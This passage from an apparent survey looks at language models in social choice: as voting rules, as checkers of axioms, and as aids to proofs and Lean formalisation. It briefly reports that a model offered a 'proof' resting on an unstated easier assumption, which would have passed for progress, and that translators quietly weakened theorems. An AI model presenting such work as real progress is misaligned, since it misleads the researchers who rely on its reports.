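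Models with greater general ability do not necessarily allocate work better. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models assigned work to a community over many rounds and received scores for efficiency and equality. Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5 High, first and second on a popular ranking of general ability, came 13th and 20th on this leaderboard.

### Accurate copies that break the axioms

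Training a model on the decisions of a good voting rule might also make it principled. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) tried this with small neural networks that take in a profile as numbers and output the winners. They trained the networks on simulated elections, with winners chosen by plurality, Borda or Copeland's rule. They call the approach axiomatic deep voting because it evaluates a network by how well it satisfies axioms as well as by its accuracy.

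One network that imitated plurality gave the wrong result in 4.6% of elections but violated neutrality in 19.5%, although plurality itself never does. The neutrality test is stricter because a profile passes only if the network's answers agree across 50 random renamings of the options, while accuracy requires one correct answer. If every renamed version had an independent 4.6% chance of error, about 90% of profiles would fail. The much lower actual rate suggests that the errors cluster in certain profiles, perhaps close elections, where an arbitrary preference for one name matters most.

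Two of the three network designs also violated anonymity. The third satisfied it automatically, because it averages its representations of the ballots before choosing a winner. Training on extra copies of elections with renamed options did not reliably help, and training on the same number of new elections generally worked at least as well.

Averaging the answers helped. Five options can be renamed in 120 ways. If the network processes all 120 versions, translates the results back and averages them, it satisfies neutrality exactly. The same method is impractical for anonymity because 55 participants can be ordered in about 10⁷³ ways, and a network can average only a sample of them.

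A language model's answers could also be averaged over several orders of the options, which takes more calls. *When the Judge Acts* tested a method that needs fewer calls, accepting the model's choice only when it is the same in every order. With one version of the prompt, 46% of cases met this condition. The model's advantage over random choice was more than twice as large in those cases as overall. A person or a fixed rule would have to decide the other cases.

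Hornischer and Terzopoulou also trained networks on axioms, with no existing rule to copy. On random elections, the best network satisfied five axioms 87.6% of the time on average, compared with 86.5% for Borda and 88.6% for Stable Voting, the best of the established rules. It chose different winners from each rule it was closely compared with in at least about 9% of elections. A learned rule can therefore compete with an established one, but this network had anonymity and neutrality built in.

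### Why consistent choices are not enough

Some tests of a model's choices don't involve a group. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested four small open models that recommended films to individual users. The models violated a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30% to 59% of cases and contraction consistency in 37% to 65%. They violated transitivity, which requires a model that prefers a to b and b to c to also prefer a to c, in 5% to 13%. The models seem to have been much less consistent when the list of films changed than when they compared pairs.

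Random variation could explain only some inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open models to compare pairs of items. One task concerned whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that random noise around a single ranking could not produce the patterns in the models' choices, even when the wording and the order of the items stayed fixed.

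A mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, often predicted new choices better. The different rankings may reflect different values, but they can also reflect confusion. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 US cities, two of its inferred rankings put Denver third and the main one put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the inferred rankings and that correlated errors might produce similar patterns. If the model does have several rankings, some of the changes on identical prompts are switches between quite different views, and a group that runs the model once gets whichever view that run happens to produce.

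A perfectly consistent model could still be a bad voting rule. For example, a model could always pick the cheapest option, whatever the participants prefer. Conversely, a model that accurately reports the majority's choice between each pair will be inconsistent in the 25-participant election, because the majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Consistency tests can show that a model is unstable, but testing whether it responds properly to participants' preferences requires changing those preferences.

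### AI systems as social choice functions

The same tests could apply to systems that nobody thinks of as voting rules. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating any deployed AI system as a social choice function, which is a voting rule that returns one winner. They write the system as

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is a user's request, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i wants from the system, and Y is the response. For a fixed request, the possible responses are the candidates and the stakeholders are the participants. The company that builds the system is not a stakeholder in this model, because it decides what f is.

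Their example is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to give information on scholarships and admission, and eight institutions each want it to feature their own programmes prominently. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot lists three computer science degrees. The question is how well that list satisfies the preferences of all ten parties.

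Anonymity is a poor starting point because a chatbot can satisfy it by ignoring all ten stakeholders. Some stakeholders may also deserve more weight because the system affects them more. Participation is more informative. It requires that stakeholder i like the response at least as much when the system receives their input Pᵢ as when it doesn't. A tester can run many requests with and without each stakeholder's input and report the share of violations. Bachmann and colleagues prefer such rates to a pass or fail result because AI systems are too complex and variable for perfect guarantees.

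Pareto efficiency is harder to test, because a response violates it if any other possible response would be better for someone and worse for nobody, and the tester cannot list all possible responses. A practical shortcut is to compare the response with f(X), the response the system gives without any stakeholder input. If every stakeholder prefers f(X), collecting their views has made the response worse for all of them. But a system could pass this test by giving their views only slight weight, so Bachmann and colleagues also suggest sampling other responses or letting stakeholders propose some.

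They also want to know whether a system repeatedly neglects the same people, which no test of a single response would show. For example, a system may reasonably leave a small university out of one answer, but not out of every relevant answer.

The proposal has no measurements yet. Each violation rate would need a baseline from repeating identical requests. If a model judges which of two responses a stakeholder prefers, its prediction errors would also introduce errors into the rate.

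### Choosing the winner or filling in the ballots

The main alternative to having the model choose directly is to have it turn each participant's text into a ballot and let a fixed rule count the ballots. If the model reads each text in a separate prompt, the order of the participants cannot matter, and an instruction hidden in one text can corrupt only one ballot. The count satisfies all the axioms that the rule satisfies, at least for the ballots it receives. Participants can check their own ballots, and anyone can repeat the count.

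The ballots can still be wrong, especially when a text says nothing about some of the options. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models questions about preferences, including some that lacked the information needed for an answer. The models did much worse on these, often because they made unstated assumptions. When they compared two sets of items, for example, they almost always preferred the set with the single best item, even if the other contained 20 items. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet then also chose it for some questions that could be answered.

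A model that chooses directly can make the same assumptions, but they are harder to find than on a ballot, where participants can see an invented preference between two bus routes attributed to them. The ballot format should therefore allow gaps, and the platform should ask participants to fill them.

The case for letting a model choose directly is that prose can include conditions that a ballot leaves out, such as accepting a road closure only if delivery vans can still enter before 8 a.m. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) provides some evidence that models use richer input. Models that divided a city budget often achieved higher average utility when they read preferences in ordinary language, or inferred them from information about voters, than when they received a table of numbers. However, this result compares types of input, so it does not show whether a model chooses better than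 a fixed rule. The paper also warns that a model's final allocation can contradict the model's reasoning.

A model can preserve the condition without choosing the winner by adding "closure with morning deliveries" to the list and letting everyone vote. Cookson and colleagues suggest a similar approach to dividing goods. The model would use the context to correct the input, for instance by identifying two items as substitutes, and a conventional algorithm would then make the allocation.

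Models can also help design the rule. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026), a model writes budgeting rules as code, and the researchers test them on many elections. The rules performed well on larger elections than those used to develop them. When voters gave numerical scores, the rules achieved higher total utility than every other rule in the comparison except the one that directly maximises it. Once the code is fixed, it always gives the same result for the same input, and people can inspect it, search for witnesses or try to prove that it satisfies an axiom.

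On current evidence, using a model to extract ballots and counting them with a fixed rule is better for binding decisions than letting the model choose directly. Errors are still possible, but people can find and correct them ballot by ballot. Letting the model choose is reasonable when little is at stake, such as when two friends are picking a restaurant. The friends can still ask it to show what different rules would recommend, but they should agree on a rule before seeing the recommendations, or each may argue for the rule that picks their favourite.

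## Asking a model whether a rule or result satisfies an axiom

A group choosing a rule for counting ballots may ask a language model which axioms each rule satisfies. After the count, people on the losing side may ask whether the result violates an axiom. If the result is a slate of written statements, the answer can depend on other statements that nobody has written.

### What would settle each question

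| Question | Proof of a violation | Proof that there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Does this rule satisfy the axiom on every profile? | One witness | An argument that covers every profile |
| Does this outcome satisfy it on this profile? | A calculation | A calculation, or a certificate that replaces a long one |
| Does this slate of texts satisfy it? | Better texts that enough participants confirm they prefer | Ratings too high for any text to beat, or a theorem about how the slate came about |

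Only some axioms can be tested with a single election. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) calls these intraprofile axioms, because checking them requires only the profile and the winners. The majority criterion is one example. Monotonicity compares two elections, so a model that reports a violation from a single result has misapplied the axiom.

A slate is harder to check because balanced justified representation (BJR) compares it with every possible text. Someone who suspects a violation has to produce a text that enough participants confirm they would rate above the statement matched to them. Even then, this rules out only one way of matching participants to statements, and the slate still satisfies BJR if a different balanced matching has no such objection against it.

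Participants' ratings can rule out some objections, as they did in the abortion pilot, and high enough ratings rule out all of them. When ratings are lower, the theorem behind *Generative Social Choice* can rule out the rest, but it assumes that the model answered every query correctly. A model's failure to find a better text is some evidence that none exists, but not proof.

### A quiz on voting theory

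Models have a mixed record on questions about rules. In *Social Choice Quiz Results* (February 2026), the social choice researcher Dominik Peters reported how ten models did on 25 multiple-choice questions. Many questions had several correct options, and a model scored a point only if it ticked every correct option and no others.

| Model | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, two attempts | 17 and 16 |
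| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 12 each |
| Grok, o3 | 8 each |
| Mistral | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 |

The marking was strict. In four of Gemini 3.1 Pro's five wrong answers, only one box was wrong.

Some errors came from repeating a standard verdict without its conditions. One question was whether Borda satisfies the majority criterion, and the right answer was "Yes for two candidates, but not for three or more candidates". With two candidates, Borda gives one point for a first place and none for a second, so it is the same as majority voting. Both Claude models answered "No", which is what a table of axioms usually shows. All the other models answered correctly.

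The number of candidates also matters for participation, the axiom that a voter should never get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no rule that always picks a single winner can satisfy both participation and the Condorcet criterion when there are at least four candidates and enough voters. With three candidates, some rules satisfy both. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Mistral model marked participation as compatible with the Condorcet criterion in general. On another question, GPT-5.1 and the Mistral model classified instant-runoff voting as satisfying participation, although the 25-participant election in the first section is a counterexample.

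The models did worse on the method of equal shares. It satisfies extended justified representation and can be computed quickly, but seven of the 11 runs also gave it properties it lacks. Five wrongly ticked Pareto efficiency, and four wrongly ticked the claim that a candidate whom everybody approves is in every winning committee. That claim fails when there is one seat and everyone approves both x and y, because either can win, so neither is in every winning committee. Only one run left out a property that the rule has. The models seem to have been too quick to attribute good properties to a well-regarded rule.

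The quiz appears to contain two errors. One question asks which methods of dividing seats among parties never take a seat away from a party because the total number of seats has grown. The published key omits Balinski and Young's quota method, although they designed it to have this property. The omission is probably because the options on the page skip a letter. No run received a point for this question, though six selected the correct four methods. Elsewhere, an option about combining two profiles seems to be missing a symbol, which makes it false as written, but the key counts it as true. If the models saw that wording, correcting both errors would leave Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20 and raise the better Gemini 3 Flash attempt from 17 to 19.

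The ranking of models is rough. All 25 questions were in one prompt, so the scores also depend on how well a model handles a long task, as Peters notes. Grok ran many web searches, while Peters turned off web access for the others where he could. Only Gemini 3 Flash had a second attempt. Its two scores differ by one point, but for three questions only one of its two answers was right. Every model in the quiz now has a stronger successor. But because wrong ticks look exactly like right ones, the quiz still gives a good reason not to accept a ticked box from any model without checking it.

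### Checking a single result

Checking one outcome might be easier for a model, because all the information is in the prompt. The best evidence comes from matching, a related problem where a procedure pairs up two groups of equal size, such as workers and employers, using their rankings of each other. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, meaning a worker and an employer who both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Stability is an intraprofile axiom, and it is simple to check by looking up four positions in the rankings for every worker and employer who are not paired together.

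*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025) tested seven models on markets with 10, 20 or 50 members on each side. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It correctly judged whether a matching was stable in 92% of cases, but it turned an unstable matching into a stable one in only 61%. On the largest markets, no model repaired more than 34% of the matchings in any of the tests. Sometimes a model received a matching with one blocking pair and returned one with several.

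Two models without special training in reasoning recognised about 80% of unstable matchings but only about 20% of stable ones. They mostly answered "unstable" and invented blocking pairs to support that answer, so a test containing only unstable matchings would have overstated their ability. The reasoning models had more trouble with matchings that had one blocking pair or none than with random matchings, which have many blocking pairs.

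Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.67% of simple questions about the rankings correctly, so misreading them was rarely the problem. But "small errors multiply", as Hosseini and colleagues write. A market of 50 has 2,450 pairs to check, and if each check had an independent 99.67% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be about 0.03%. When the task was to produce a stable matching from scratch, fine-tuning raised one open model's success rate to 100% on small and medium markets, but the model still failed on every large one.

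These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would surely do better. The improvement hardly matters in practice, because a short program checks all 2,450 pairs without error in well under a second. A model is more useful for writing that program than for checking the pairs itself.

### Certificates for results that are hard to check

Some axioms are hard for programs to check too. A committee violates Pareto efficiency if another committee gives every participant at least as many approved winners and gives somebody more. With 50 candidates and ten seats, there are about 10 billion committees to compare. Peters, Vaish and Yadav (2026) note in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* that this check is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

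The core, a strong axiom of proportional representation, has the same difficulty. With n participants and k seats, a group is entitled to choose one candidate for every n/k members. A committee is in the core if no group can choose a set of candidates, within its entitlement, such that every member approves more candidates in the set than in the committee. If a model named such a group and its candidates, anyone could verify the example, but the model's claim that no such group exists would be very weak evidence.

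Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, give a certificate that proves a committee is in the core. Every participant has one unit of money, pays some of it to winners they approve, and keeps the rest in reserve. The payments must meet three conditions:

- Each participant's reserve is at least as large as any single payment they make.
- No winner receives more than n/k.
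- The supporters of each losing candidate hold less than n/k in reserve between them.

Suppose six participants fill three seats, so n/k is 2. Four of them approve a, b and c, and the other two approve only d. For the committee a, b, d, each of the four can pay a third to a and a third to b and keep a third, while the other two each pay half to d and keep half. The winners receive 4/3, 4/3 and 1, and the supporters of c hold 4/3 in reserve, so every condition holds. For the committee a, b, c, the two supporters of d have no winner to pay, so they hold 2 in reserve, which is too much. They can also object to this committee, because two people are enough to claim a seat for d.

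To prove that the certificate works, suppose a group could afford a set T that all its members prefer to the committee. Let each member pay the winners in T what they paid before, and pay their whole reserve to every losing candidate in T that they approve. Each member approves more candidates in T than in the committee, so each approved winner missing from T has a replacement that receives at least as much. At least one more losing candidate also receives the reserve, so the member pays at least 1 in total. The last two conditions mean that the candidates in T receive less than n/k each on average, so the group has too few members to afford T.

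Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds such payments or shows that none exist. If none exist, the committee may still be in the core, because the payments prove a slightly stronger property that Becker and colleagues call core+. A stricter axiom that people can check may often be more useful than a weaker one that they can't. No similar certificate exists yet for slates of text, where the number of losing candidates is unlimited.

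### From an answer to evidence

The failures in the quiz and the matching test suggest a procedure for using a model without trusting its verdict:

1. Fix the definitions. Write down the rule, how it breaks ties, whether it may return several winners, and how many candidates and participants the claim covers.
2. Ask for a witness or a proof, and allow the model to report that it found neither.
3. Run any witness through a program that applies the rule and tests the axiom. Try the program first on cases with known answers.
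4. If the model offers a proof, have it translate the proof into Lean so that a computer can check it. A person should then read the statement that Lean has checked.

The question about equal shares and Pareto efficiency shows why the first step matters. Sixteen participants fill four seats as follows:

| Candidate | Approved by participants |
|---|---|
| a | 1 to 6 |
| b | 7 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 4, 7 and 8 |
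| d | 4 to 6, 9 and 10 |
| e | 1 to 3 and 11 to 13 |
| f | 4 to 6 and 14 to 16 |

Each participant has one unit of money, and a seat costs four. In each round, the rule elects the candidate whose supporters can pay for the seat with the smallest individual payments. At the start, a, c, e and f tie with six supporters each. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, it elects a, which leaves participants 1 to 6 with a third of a unit each. The supporters of c and d can then no longer afford a seat, while b, e and f each have supporters with exactly four units left in total. The winners are a, b, e and f.

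Replacing a and b with c and d would leave 15 participants with as many approved winners as before and give participant 4 one more, so the profile is a counterexample to Pareto efficiency. But if the rule breaks the first tie in favour of e, it elects e, f and b and then runs out of affordable candidates. If it then fills the empty seat with c, the committee is Pareto efficient and the profile is no longer a counterexample. A model and a sceptical reader could therefore both calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they assumed different ways of breaking ties or filling the empty seat.

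A search that finds no violation also needs a careful description. If a program tries all 7,776 profiles with five participants and three candidates and finds no violation, it has proved the claim only for elections of that size. The claim might still fail with a fourth candidate, which is how many it takes for participation and the Condorcet criterion to conflict.

Other people should be able to repeat the check. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues say a complete record for their benchmark on strategic voting should include the profiles, the definitions of the rules, the tie-breaking orders, the prompts and the model's raw responses. The same list would work here, with the Lean files added.

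### Theorems that models helped to find

Models have also contributed to new results in social choice. For years, a central open question in the field was whether every approval election has a committee in the core. Researchers had settled special cases. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) covers elections with up to seven different ballots, and *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) covers committees of nine. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then found a rule that always selects a committee in the core, and a proof that it does.

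The rule, called the harmonic entropy rule, selects a committee whose supporters can spread their money as evenly as possible between reserves and payments, without overpaying any winner. If the supporters of a losing candidate held n/k or more in reserve, replacing one of the winners with that candidate would improve the score. The best committee therefore has no such losing candidate, so it has a valid certificate. A search that makes one swap at a time also reaches a committee in the core reasonably quickly.

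The researchers still steered the work. They began by looking for an approximate result. Over a long session, they kept prompting for better bounds and other approaches, and they suggested aiming for core+ instead of the core alone. They then rewrote the proofs for human readers. The ABCVotingLean project has verified in Lean that a committee in the core always exists. No known rule satisfied the core when Peters set his quiz in February, so "core" was a wrong answer for every rule known then, but by the autumn one rule satisfied it.

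*Stable Menus of Public Goods* (Fish, 2026) gives a better idea of how often such attempts succeed, because it reports a planned series of them. In the problem it studies, which resembles choosing a slate, a planner offers a menu of goods and each person uses the one they like best. A menu is stable if at least t people use each good on it and fewer than u people prefer any given missing good to everything on it. Suppose three people rank the goods 1, 2, 3, another three rank them 2, 3, 1 and the last three rank them 3, 1, 2. With t = 4 and u = 7, offering only good 1 is stable, because only six people prefer good 3. With u = 6, those six are enough to make the menu unstable, and the same happens with good 2 or good 3 alone. Menus of two or three goods also fail, because at least one good has only three users, so no stable menu exists.

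The open question is how large u must be, compared with t, to guarantee a stable menu. In 2025, Fish and her co-authors showed that for seven or more goods, the ratio (u − 1)/(t − 1) may need to be about 2.09, and that a ratio of g − 2 is enough for g goods if everyone ranks all of them. Fish later asked GPT-5.5 Pro ten times to raise the lower bound of 2.09 and ten times to reduce the upper bound of g − 2. It raised the lower bound every time, usually to 2.5, by extending a known construction to nine goods. A longer process, in which a Claude model repeatedly prompted GPT-5.5 Pro to improve its result, raised the bound to about 2.67.

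The attempts to lower the second number were less impressive. Eight of the ten improvements were nearly trivial, and some only restored a fraction that the original paper had rounded off. One was substantial. It relied on a technique that the original paper had not used and gave a bound of roughly g/2 + log₂(g + 1), which reduces the ratio for 20 goods from 18 to about 14.4. Fish thinks the model is "lazy", in that it stops after any progress, and that hints about promising directions may lead it to attempt larger improvements.

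One attempt also produced a "proof" of g − 3 that relied on an assumption making the problem much easier. Fish checked the proofs by hand and did not count this one, though its final formula alone would have passed for progress.

Models often make mistakes even in projects that eventually succeed. For *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (2026), researchers asked a model for a fast algorithm for a family of committee rules on a restricted kind of profile. The first algorithm it proposed didn't work. When they pointed this out, it suggested essentially the right approach but repeatedly failed to prove that the approach was correct. When they asked about one remaining mathematical step separately, the first reply contained a correct proof.

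Concrete examples are easier to trust than arguments like these. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) presents a case in which no division of indivisible goods satisfies envy-freeness up to any good, a fairness axiom. A satisfiability solver found the first such case without AI, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 later helped the researchers find a simpler one. The nine-seat paper relies on a written proof and on exact certificates that readers can check with the published programs, and it does not treat AI output as mathematical evidence.

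### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended axiom. Suppose a model defines the majority criterion as "a candidate whom every participant ranks first wins". Lean would accept a proof that Borda satisfies the "majority criterion", because Borda satisfies this weaker property. A model could also write a definition that nothing can meet. If it defines a clone as a candidate ranked both directly above and directly below the original in the same ranking, no candidate is a clone, and every rule satisfies independence of clones.

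Two projects, both named EconCSLib, are building libraries of Lean definitions and proofs for this field, and they treat the problem differently. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a library in which experts supervise the definitions and AI tools do much of the routine proof work. It has more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas, including Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It can also store open problems as precise statements without proofs, so that a model can attempt one and Lean can check it. Bei and colleagues found AI tools very effective at filling in short proofs and repairing old ones, but warn that the tools may write statements that don't capture the intended object.

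*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents a more automated library for researchers who don't know Lean. A model reads a paper, translates its definitions and theorems into Lean, and writes the proofs. By July 2026 the library covered 20 papers in full, with nearly a million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read most of this code, because the definitions and theorems from each paper go into one short file that a person can compare with the original.

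Garg found that errors are most common in this translation. Sometimes the model put a claim among a theorem's assumptions instead of proving it, so the theorem was true but much weaker than the paper's. To catch such errors, one model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. Garg warns that the checking models may repeat the translator's mistakes, and Kohli's panel of nine models illustrates the same risk. People had rarely used the review screen. Garg admits that even he can't easily tell whether one of the library's definitions matches the intended concept.

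Translation can also reveal errors in the papers. One theorem with a strict inequality needed an assumption that the paper didn't state. Garg reports no fatal mistakes so far, but several minor ones and some true theorems with incorrect proofs. At list prices, the computing for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,000, though a subscription covered it.

A group can easily test a formal definition on rules whose verdicts are already known. Before using a formal majority criterion on a new rule, the group can ask for a Lean proof that plurality satisfies it and that Borda violates it on the five-participant profile from the first section. The version with "every participant" fails this test, because nobody can prove that Borda violates it. The empty definition of a clone also fails, because plurality would then satisfy the clone axiom when it shouldn't.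 These tests can't catch every error, but they don't require the group to trust the model that wrote the definition.

It also helps to reuse definitions that other people have already examined. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2025) published a computer-checked impossibility theorem in the library of Isabelle, another proof assistant. It shows that no rule for dividing seats among parties by approval ballots can combine anonymity, strategyproofness and a basic form of proportional representation. Anyone applying the theorem to a new rule still has to check that its definition of representation matches their own.

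### How often a rule violates an axiom

A town can have proof that its voting rule violates an axiom without knowing how likely the problem is in its own elections. For small elections, a program can count every case. With five participants and three candidates, a majority ranks the same candidate first in 4,896 of the 7,776 possible profiles. Borda elects somebody else in 60 of them. If every profile is equally likely, Borda violates the majority criterion in 0.8% of all elections, or 1.2% of those in which the criterion applies.

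This number depends heavily on what counts as a violation. In another 420 profiles, the majority's favourite ties for first place under Borda. Counting these as violations raises the rate from 0.8% to 6.2%.

How often a rule violates an axiom also depends on which profiles occur. Borda never violates the majority criterion if all participants always agree. But suppose each of the five participants independently has an equal chance of holding the ranking (a, b, c) or (b, c, a). Borda then violates the criterion whenever exactly three of them hold the first ranking, which happens 31% of the time.

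Caiata and colleagues apply this idea to rules that elect committees. They generate elections from distributions ranging from completely random rankings to identical ones, and also use real ballots. For each rule, they measure how often the committee violates axioms such as the core, justified representation and Pareto efficiency. They also train neural networks to choose committees with as few violations as possible, and report that the networks can outperform traditional rules.

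Some violations are unavoidable. One of the axioms, local stability, forbids any committee for which at least n/k participants all prefer the same losing candidate to every winner. In some profiles, no committee meets this condition, so even a perfect rule would have a violation rate above zero. Reporting how many of the test profiles have a committee that satisfies the axiom therefore helps readers interpret the rates.

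A rule with a low average violation rate can still have a serious weakness. A violation in one profile out of 10,000 may be harmless when profiles arise by chance, but not when somebody can arrange the false ballots or extra candidates that produce it. The worst case therefore matters more for axioms that protect against manipulation. For axioms such as the majority criterion, a town could apply each rule it is considering to the ballots from its past votes and count the violations. A language model can write the program, and the town can test it on the five-participant profile before relying on the result.
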